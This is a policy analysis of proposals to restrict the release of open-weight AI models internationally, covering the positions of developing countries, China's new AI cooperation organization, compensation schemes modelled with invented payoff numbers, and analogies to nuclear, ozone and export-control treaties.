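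UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the meeting to give billions of excluded people access to AI, and said that any future agreement must put safety first (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). By safety he mainly meant protecting children from manipulation and abuse. Ten days later in Shanghai, he called open source an important way to share AI's capabilities and praised China's experience with open models, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

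The scientific panel presented a report in Geneva that its 40 experts had written in three months. One of them, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said that open-source AI offers the Global South a technical path suited to local needs. This was his own argument, and it benefits China. He also said that many developing countries lack people who can evaluate models, audit their security and set standards (新华网). If a treaty required tests before publication, these countries would have to trust other governments' results.

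The South Centre, a Geneva organisation of developing countries, gave the Dialogue a more specific list of demands. It wants governments to promote open-source AI for local applications, set up a global AI fund and make technology transfer mandatory (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026)). It also wants developing countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource and share in the profits from its use. Sharing in those profits can conflict with promoting open-source AI, because if a developer trains on a country's data and publishes the weights, people everywhere can use what the model learned without paying that country.

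Developing countries have sometimes acknowledged severe risks from AI. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Kenya later joined an international network of AI safety institutes. But Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that safety commitments framed around catastrophe win little support in many countries, where people worry more about AI displacing informal workers and lowering the value of their labour.

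### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. The twenty-ninth country appears to be China. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and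 China had become the first to ratify the agreement (新华网).

Most African and Latin American countries were not among the July signatories. The countries that signed want different things. Iran and Russia face heavy American sanctions, so they lose little by joining a Chinese-led organisation. Indonesia and Brazil trade widely with both powers and still need American licences for advanced chips. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, called the organisation's creation historic and said that no country should remain merely a consumer of AI.

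The organisation's main functions include supporting an open-source ecosystem, harmonising technical standards and making systems compatible (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). Chinese sources list three tasks: helping countries build AI capacity, matching countries that have AI resources with those that need them, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. Open source and industrial cooperation both come under the second.

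The organisation has no announced power to inspect developers or restrict models. According to the Chinese account in 新华网, it is a platform for exchange, and joining will not place "unnecessary constraints and limits" on a country's AI development. A member could quote that promise against a release ban. But because the promise covers only "unnecessary" limits, China could also argue that a particular limit was necessary and use the organisation to persuade other members.

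Members may also cooperate with anyone else. Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, cites a Reuters report that the American government had drafted, but not sent, a letter telling 35 partner countries to prefer its coalition to the Chinese one. Some governments dislike such a choice. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, told the Shanghai conference that his country supports an open, "multi-aligned" system.

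### Do free weights create dependence?

In 2006 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Western lenders had offered nothing comparable, and ZTE did not require Ethiopia to open its telecoms market to competition. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded huge contracts without competitive bids and took on debts that would take more than a decade to repay. It became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

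Sharma fears that open weights could lead to the same result. The model is free, but a government also needs chips, cloud services, software and trained engineers, and Chinese companies sell or sponsor all of them. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model. It has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, thirty times as many as Xi offered places to across all developing countries. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's newest model running on the day it came out in 2026.

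Sharma argues that countries using an open model depend on its developer for the next release. A country that builds its services on Qwen will want a better Qwen in a year, and only Alibaba can supply it. She accepts that nobody can switch off downloaded weights, and adds that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes days rather than years.

Developing countries' dependence on Chinese AI companies is weak for now, because other companies also publish good models. It would grow if a country's engineers knew only Chinese tools, or if most other suppliers stopped publishing. A release ban could therefore increase the dependence that American officials worry about, because more countries would have to rent strong new models from American or Chinese companies.

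In 2025, Malaysia's government announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia was free to use the weights, but the United States still had influence over which chips they ran on, making hardware the weaker point.

American technology can create the same problem. Two civil-society coalitions have complained that even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution, according to Third World Network. The coalitions want a worldwide public computing facility open to researchers in developing countries. Some middle powers are considering a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that belongs to neither superpower. According to the Stanford memo, this would work only if many governments agreed on common standards and bought together, and Washington could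 use bilateral deals to divide them.

### Could these states block a treaty?

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the United States, China and the EU could agree on a release limit without asking anyone else. Developing countries would have more power if these model producers wanted a UN text, and how much more would depend on the forum.

A single country can block a decision in a body that works by consensus. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty is still not in force, because its drafters required ratification by 44 named states, including India, Pakistan and Egypt. Negotiators of limits on model weights could avoid that mistake by requiring ratification only by the main producer states.

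The Group of 77 has enough members to form a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if they all vote together. They could reject a text or adopt one of their own, but they could not make the producers obey it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The Security Council can impose duties on every country, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. All three established producer states are permanent members with a veto, so they could try to do the same for dangerous weights. But they would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American states hold seven of the ten elected seats. If all seven abstained, the resolution would fail with at most eight votes. That is unlikely, partly because rich countries such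 as Japan often hold one of the Asia-Pacific seats.

These states would probably have more influence on a treaty's enforcement than on its adoption. A government that stayed outside the treaty could let a website in its territory offer a leaked model worldwide. It could also welcome a developer that wanted to avoid the rules, but the developer would need chips. The United States already requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which would give it a way to prevent large training runs there. Licences would do much less to stop a website, which needs only storage and an internet connection.

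Governments that considered a release treaty unfair would have little reason to help remove copies, investigate leaks or prosecute violators. In 2004, several developing countries complained that the Security Council's fifteen members were making law for everyone else, and poorer states have often lacked the staff to carry out what the Council ordered. A release treaty would need governments to cooperate much more quickly than they have on the Council's orders.

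A dangerous release could also do serious harm to some of these countries. In 2022 a criminal gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies with ransomware, and the president declared a national emergency. The attackers did not need an AI model that could build exploits by itself. Criminals with such a model would find a small state with old software and few security experts an easy target.

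## What terms could make a limit acceptable to these states?

A release limit would give a country like Costa Rica some protection from criminals and deprive it of cheap, strong models. Every state has to make some version of this trade. It gains by signing if

harm avoided + compensation > lost advantage + lost sovereignty + lost access

Harm avoided is the damage from attacks and accidents that the limit prevents. Compensation is whatever other states offer in return. Lost advantage covers the customers, money and influence that a country's developers gain by publishing. Lost access is the value of the open models that people can no longer download. Lost sovereignty includes foreign influence over a state's rules and dependence on foreign providers.

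### A worked example with invented numbers

The points below are invented. They describe a ban that prevents 90% of the harm from open releases if every producer joins. The leading producer sells mostly closed models, the trailing producer competes by publishing its models, and the user state only downloads them.

| Invented points | Leading producer | Trailing producer | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
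| Harm without a ban | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Harm avoided (90%) | 45 | 36 | 18 |
| Lost advantage | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Lost sovereignty | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lost access | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Result without compensation | +20 | −9 | −7 |

The leader gains and the other two lose. But the leader could give the trailing producer 10 points and the user state 8, which would leave the leader with +2 and the others with +1 each. A deal is therefore possible, though a small error in anyone's estimates would ruin it.

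The state leading in AI usually has more to lose from an agreement to stop AI development. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a trailing state might have to offer the leader concessions, although even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race might join. A release ban does not restrict the leader's closed models, so it is the trailing state producing open models that needs persuading.

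The user state is in a weaker position than its −7 suggests. If the producers agree to a limit, it loses the open models and gets most of the protection whether or not it signs. Signing would leave it only slightly worse off, so a modest offer might persuade it to sign, though perhaps not to help remove illegal copies.

### One state outside the ban

Suppose a fourth state refuses to join, and its developers publish models as capable as the banned ones. Criminals can use those instead, so the ban prevents only 20% of the harm. The loss of access also shrinks to 1, 1 and 3 points, because everyone else can use the fourth state's models too.

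- Leading producer: 10 − (10 + 10 + 1) = −11
- Trailing producer: 8 − (30 + 10 + 1) = −33
- User state: 4 − (0 + 10 + 3) = −9

All three now lose, and none of them has a surplus to compensate the others. The trailing producer would be foolish to sign before the outsider does, and an outsider that understood this could demand a lot in return for signing.

A state outside the ban undermines it less if its models are less capable, because the ban still delays the public release of dangerous models until that state catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause in development, and that under a US-Chinese agreement without global enforcement, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. Likewise, the UAE could not yet defeat a release ban set at Kimi K3's level, because its K2-Horizon is well behind K3.

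Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. In the founding models summarised by *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives, because each would rather benefit from the others' efforts. Such low participation is a serious problem for limiting pollution, which comes from everywhere, but less of a problem for limiting the strongest open models, because two or three producers currently publish nearly all of them.

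In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they may prefer a joint pause but worry about being the only one to stop. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. The model assumes a contest with a winner, which is a poor description of publishing model weights, but the worry about stopping alone applies there too.

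A treaty can reduce that worry by taking effect only once enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications to take effect, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. A release ban could wait for the United States, China and the EU to join, so that no producer would have to withhold models alone.

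### Access in return for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. In UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Article II bars these states from acquiring them and Article III requires the states to accept inspections. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that states have a right to these benefits only if they keep their non-proliferation promises.

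The equivalent for AI would be to guarantee states that accept a release ban the use of strong closed models. But a supplier can sell a reactor without selling a bomb, whereas a general-purpose model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Article IV also sets no quantities or dates, so a disappointed state would struggle to prove that its suppliers had broken their promise.

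The part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closest to a release ban is Article I, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". They gave up almost nothing by promising this, because they had no wish to transfer them. A release ban would require China to give up something it values, since Moonshot and DeepSeek built their reputations by releasing model weights.

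### Payments and trade bans

The Montreal Protocol combined a reward for joining with a penalty for staying out. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that fully complied with the rules. UNEP's *Article 10* provides for a fund that pays developing countries' "all agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of obeying the rules.

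China and India both refused to join at first. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that China decided to join once richer countries agreed to the fund, because it wanted substitute chemicals for its export industries. India feared depending on chemicals it could not make, and pressed for the technology as well as the money. It eventually joined for the payments and to avoid trade sanctions. By then its potential export market was shrinking, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

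India's old fear is much like its present worry about closed American models. Finished services would probably not satisfy India, but help with chips, training and private copies of model weights might.

The Multilateral Fund for ozone protection was cheap. Its listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total $6.2 billion, or about $170 million a year. That amount would buy little in AI, where Indian commentators have proposed spending $5 billion a year on India alone.

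Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the Montreal Protocol, and a limit on releasing model weights raises further doubts. Factories could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, but a ministry that wants open weights for independence would find a hosted model a poor substitute. The reputation Moonshot would lose by withholding its weights would also be much harder to value than the conversion of a refrigerator factory. Finally, customs officers cannot stop people from downloading weights the way they can stop a shipment of chemicals.

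Trade penalties would have to target chips and AI services. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international body to certify countries. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could work on the UAE, which needs American chips, but it would work less well on China, which already faces American chip controls.

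The United States could instead offer to relax those controls, which is probably the compensation China would value most. But many American officials share Amodei's view that the controls are the main protection against a Chinese military lead in AI. The United States might therefore refuse to relax them even if it would gain from a release ban.

### Publication and inspection

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, does not restrict publication. Its general notes on technology and software exempt anything "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further spread. The exemption helped make the controls acceptable to countries with universities and open-source programmers, because members did not have to censor journals.

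The same exemption would defeat a release ban, because a developer could exempt a model from control by publishing it. Negotiators would have to remove the exemption for weights above the threshold, but they could keep it for research papers, code and smaller models. The comparison with Wassenaar is limited because its members never set out to stop publication, they make their own licensing decisions under non-binding rules, and China is not among them.

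In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published research on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He got the licence, but the case shows that a democracy can review a dangerous publication in advance.

Efforts to verify the Biological Weapons Convention met a different difficulty. The convention's members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and factories and admit visitors. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that visits would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial secrets and biodefence work.

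A release ban partly avoids this problem, because a published model is visible to everyone, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. But the problem returns if the treaty requires foreign experts to examine models before publication, because Moonshot and OpenAI would both worry about what those experts might learn.

### What weaker limits would ask of a producer

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. The UN climate convention of 1992 had almost universal membership and perfect compliance because it required no cuts. AI summit declarations have the same weakness. Barrett recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. For open models, that would mean starting with whichever limit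 states can enforce.

| Limit | What a producer must do | What it may still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing before release | Give testers the model and wait for results | Publish, unless the results can block release | Advisory tests may change nothing |
| Delayed release | Keep the weights private for a fixed period | Sell a hosted service, then publish | Misuse starts after the delay |
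| Tiered access | Check who receives the weights and why | Supply approved users | Any recipient may leak them |
| Ban on dangerous biological or cyber capabilities | Withhold models that fail a test | Publish all others | Other dangers remain |

A requirement to test models before release would disrupt producers least. Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra tests, in which its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. If the same rule applied to every developer, careful ones would not fall behind because they took time to test.

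States would find it difficult to agree on who could block a release. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, wants a treaty that gives a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other veto releases by its own developers, such as China's Moonshot or America's Nvidia. They might accept a system in which each government can block its own developers' models and shares the test results with its partners. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei favours exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That would help developers like India's Sarvam.

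A delay would give defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix software flaws. A six-month delay would extend the lag that AISI measured in hacking to between ten and thirteen months. The extra time would help less against biological attacks, where Amodei expects defences to take years to build.

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights eleven days after launching its hosted service. A six-month delay would use up much of a model's time near the frontier. Moonshot would be the only company selling the model during those months, but it would need many chips to serve enough customers to benefit. Because Chinese producers have fewer chips than American ones, the same delay would hurt them more.

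Tiered access would protect sovereignty better than a hosted service, because an approved ministry could keep the weights on its own computers. Petropoulos and colleagues compare it to restricted medical databases. The danger is that every new recipient could leak the file. If each one had a 1% chance of doing so in a year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and

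1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

with a hundred. Giving copies to every government that wanted one could turn tiered access into a slow public release.

A ban limited to biological weapons looks the most acceptable of these limits. Suppose, in the invented example, that it prevented 40% of the total harm but took 8, 12 and 5 points from the three states. Even without compensation, the leader would gain 20 − 8 = 12 points, the trailing producer 16 − 12 = 4 and the user state 8 − 5 = 3. A capable outsider could still defeat the ban, but it would have to defend publishing a tool for making biological weapons.

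A ban on cyber capabilities would be harder for these states to accept than one on biology. Developers can try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data without making a model much worse at office work. But a model that writes and repairs software well will also tend to be good at finding flaws in it, and coding is one of the main reasons people use these models. Hugging Face's staff also needed an open Chinese model to analyse the July break-in. Negotiators could therefore start with biology and require only testing and a delay before the release of models with cyber capabilities.

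### Would guaranteed access to closed models be enough?

The simplest offer to a user state is a promise that its people can always use the best closed models. This would replace much of the lost access, but it would not restore any lost sovereignty because the provider would keep control of the weights.

The American order of June 2026 gave governments reason to doubt such a promise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that day. Anthropic disagreed with the order but had to obey it, so a contract with the company would not have protected a foreign ministry's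 access.

Even close allies had to wait for access before the June order. The EU got to use Anthropic's Mythos model about two months after the first American organisations did, according to Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*. Shamir thinks European leaders could have negotiated guaranteed early access. He also suggests that Europe host more of the data centres American companies need, which would make a cut-off more damaging to the United States. But the order applied to people by nationality, so servers in France would not have kept the service running for French users.

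The promise could be taken more seriously because the order lasted less than three weeks, and Shamir expected little short-term damage because other models were good enough for most work. But he counts open models, which are only months behind the frontier, among those other models. A release ban would therefore remove some of the alternatives that made the cut-off bearable.

A credible guarantee would need terms that the June order could not have overridden so easily:

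- **Notice.** The supplier's government would promise several months' warning, except in a narrowly defined emergency, and would have to give its reasons to the other parties.
- **A local copy.** The supplier would place the weights in a secure facility in the user state, under rules on who could use them and for what. The provider could withhold the next model but could not switch this one off.
- **More than one supplier.** American, European and Chinese companies would all offer access, so that one government's order would not cut off everything.
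- **Open models below the limit.** Producers would keep publishing models that passed the tests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, already wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

The local copy would do the most for sovereignty but would carry the same risk of leaks as tiered access. American companies and security officials would also resist it more than any other term, since a stolen copy of a frontier model would be very valuable.

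None of this would compensate China, which has its own strong models and little reason to trust American ones. If the United States would not relax chip controls, it could at least accept equal duties for closed models, such as required testing and protection against theft. Chinese officials could then say that the agreement restrained American companies too.

### Checking that states keep their promises

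A release ban would not require inspectors to work out whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, which is the first step in the chip monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. An illegal release would be obvious, but treaty partners might still disagree about whether the model was over the limit and who was to blame.

Anyone can test what a published model can do, so a capability threshold is easier to check than a compute threshold, which depends on the developer's records.

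Blame is harder to assign because a government could let an anonymous account post a model and then claim that thieves had taken it. Experts could compare the file with the developer's earlier models, but this would not reveal who leaked it or why. The treaty could hold states responsible for leaks from their companies, whatever the cause, which would also encourage better security. Modified copies would remain a problem. The American technology companies that defended open weights in July conceded that such copies are difficult to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

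*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause in AI development can support. In the model, two rivals can keep to a pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster each month and leave the other side less time to respond. With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

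A release ban should be easier to monitor than a pause, but a violation would leave no time to respond. Sanctions could only deter the next release. To prevent the first, partners would want a register of models near the limit, shared test results and security audits. These measures would raise the American objection of 2001 again, and Gan's model leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect. His clock also applies in another way, because as training methods improve, more developers can reach a fixed level of capability, and the number of potential outsiders grows each year.

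### Events that could change the calculation

A disaster would raise every state's estimate of the harm a limit would prevent. When British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, the shock helped push rich countries to act, according to Pfluger, but China and India still held out for money. A major attack with an open model might likewise lead producers to negotiate without ending the argument over compensation. Smaller incidents seem to have less effect. Neither China nor the United States has banned open releases since the autumn attacks on South Korean banks, which reportedly involved a DeepSeek model.

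Test scores alone may not persuade these states to accept a limit either. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b despite its high score on questions relevant to biological weapons. A demonstration that a model had helped someone make a pathogen would be much harder to dismiss, and Webster thinks it is one of the events that could change Beijing's position.

Governments' fears matter as much as the true risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI is rising, citing opinion polls and open letters by researchers. The September call for mandatory testing is stronger evidence because its 22 signatories run governments. But the leaders of the United States, China and France were not among the first signatories.

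If the United States cut off access a second time, guaranteed access would be almost worthless as compensation for accepting a limit. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the first cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and Shamir reports that politicians as different as Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty after it. A few years of uninterrupted service might slowly restore confidence.

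Chinese companies could also reduce the compensation needed for a deal by publishing fewer model weights for their own reasons. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed and then changed its mind. In the invented example, if the trailing producer lost an advantage worth 10 points instead of 30, its result would rise from −9 to +11 and it would no longer need compensation.

Better safeguards would make a limit less of a burden for everyone. Amodei points to research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio, an American technology company. This method could let a developer separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a model and leave it out of the published version, so more models could pass a test before release. Testers would still have to check that users could not easily restore the missing knowledge.
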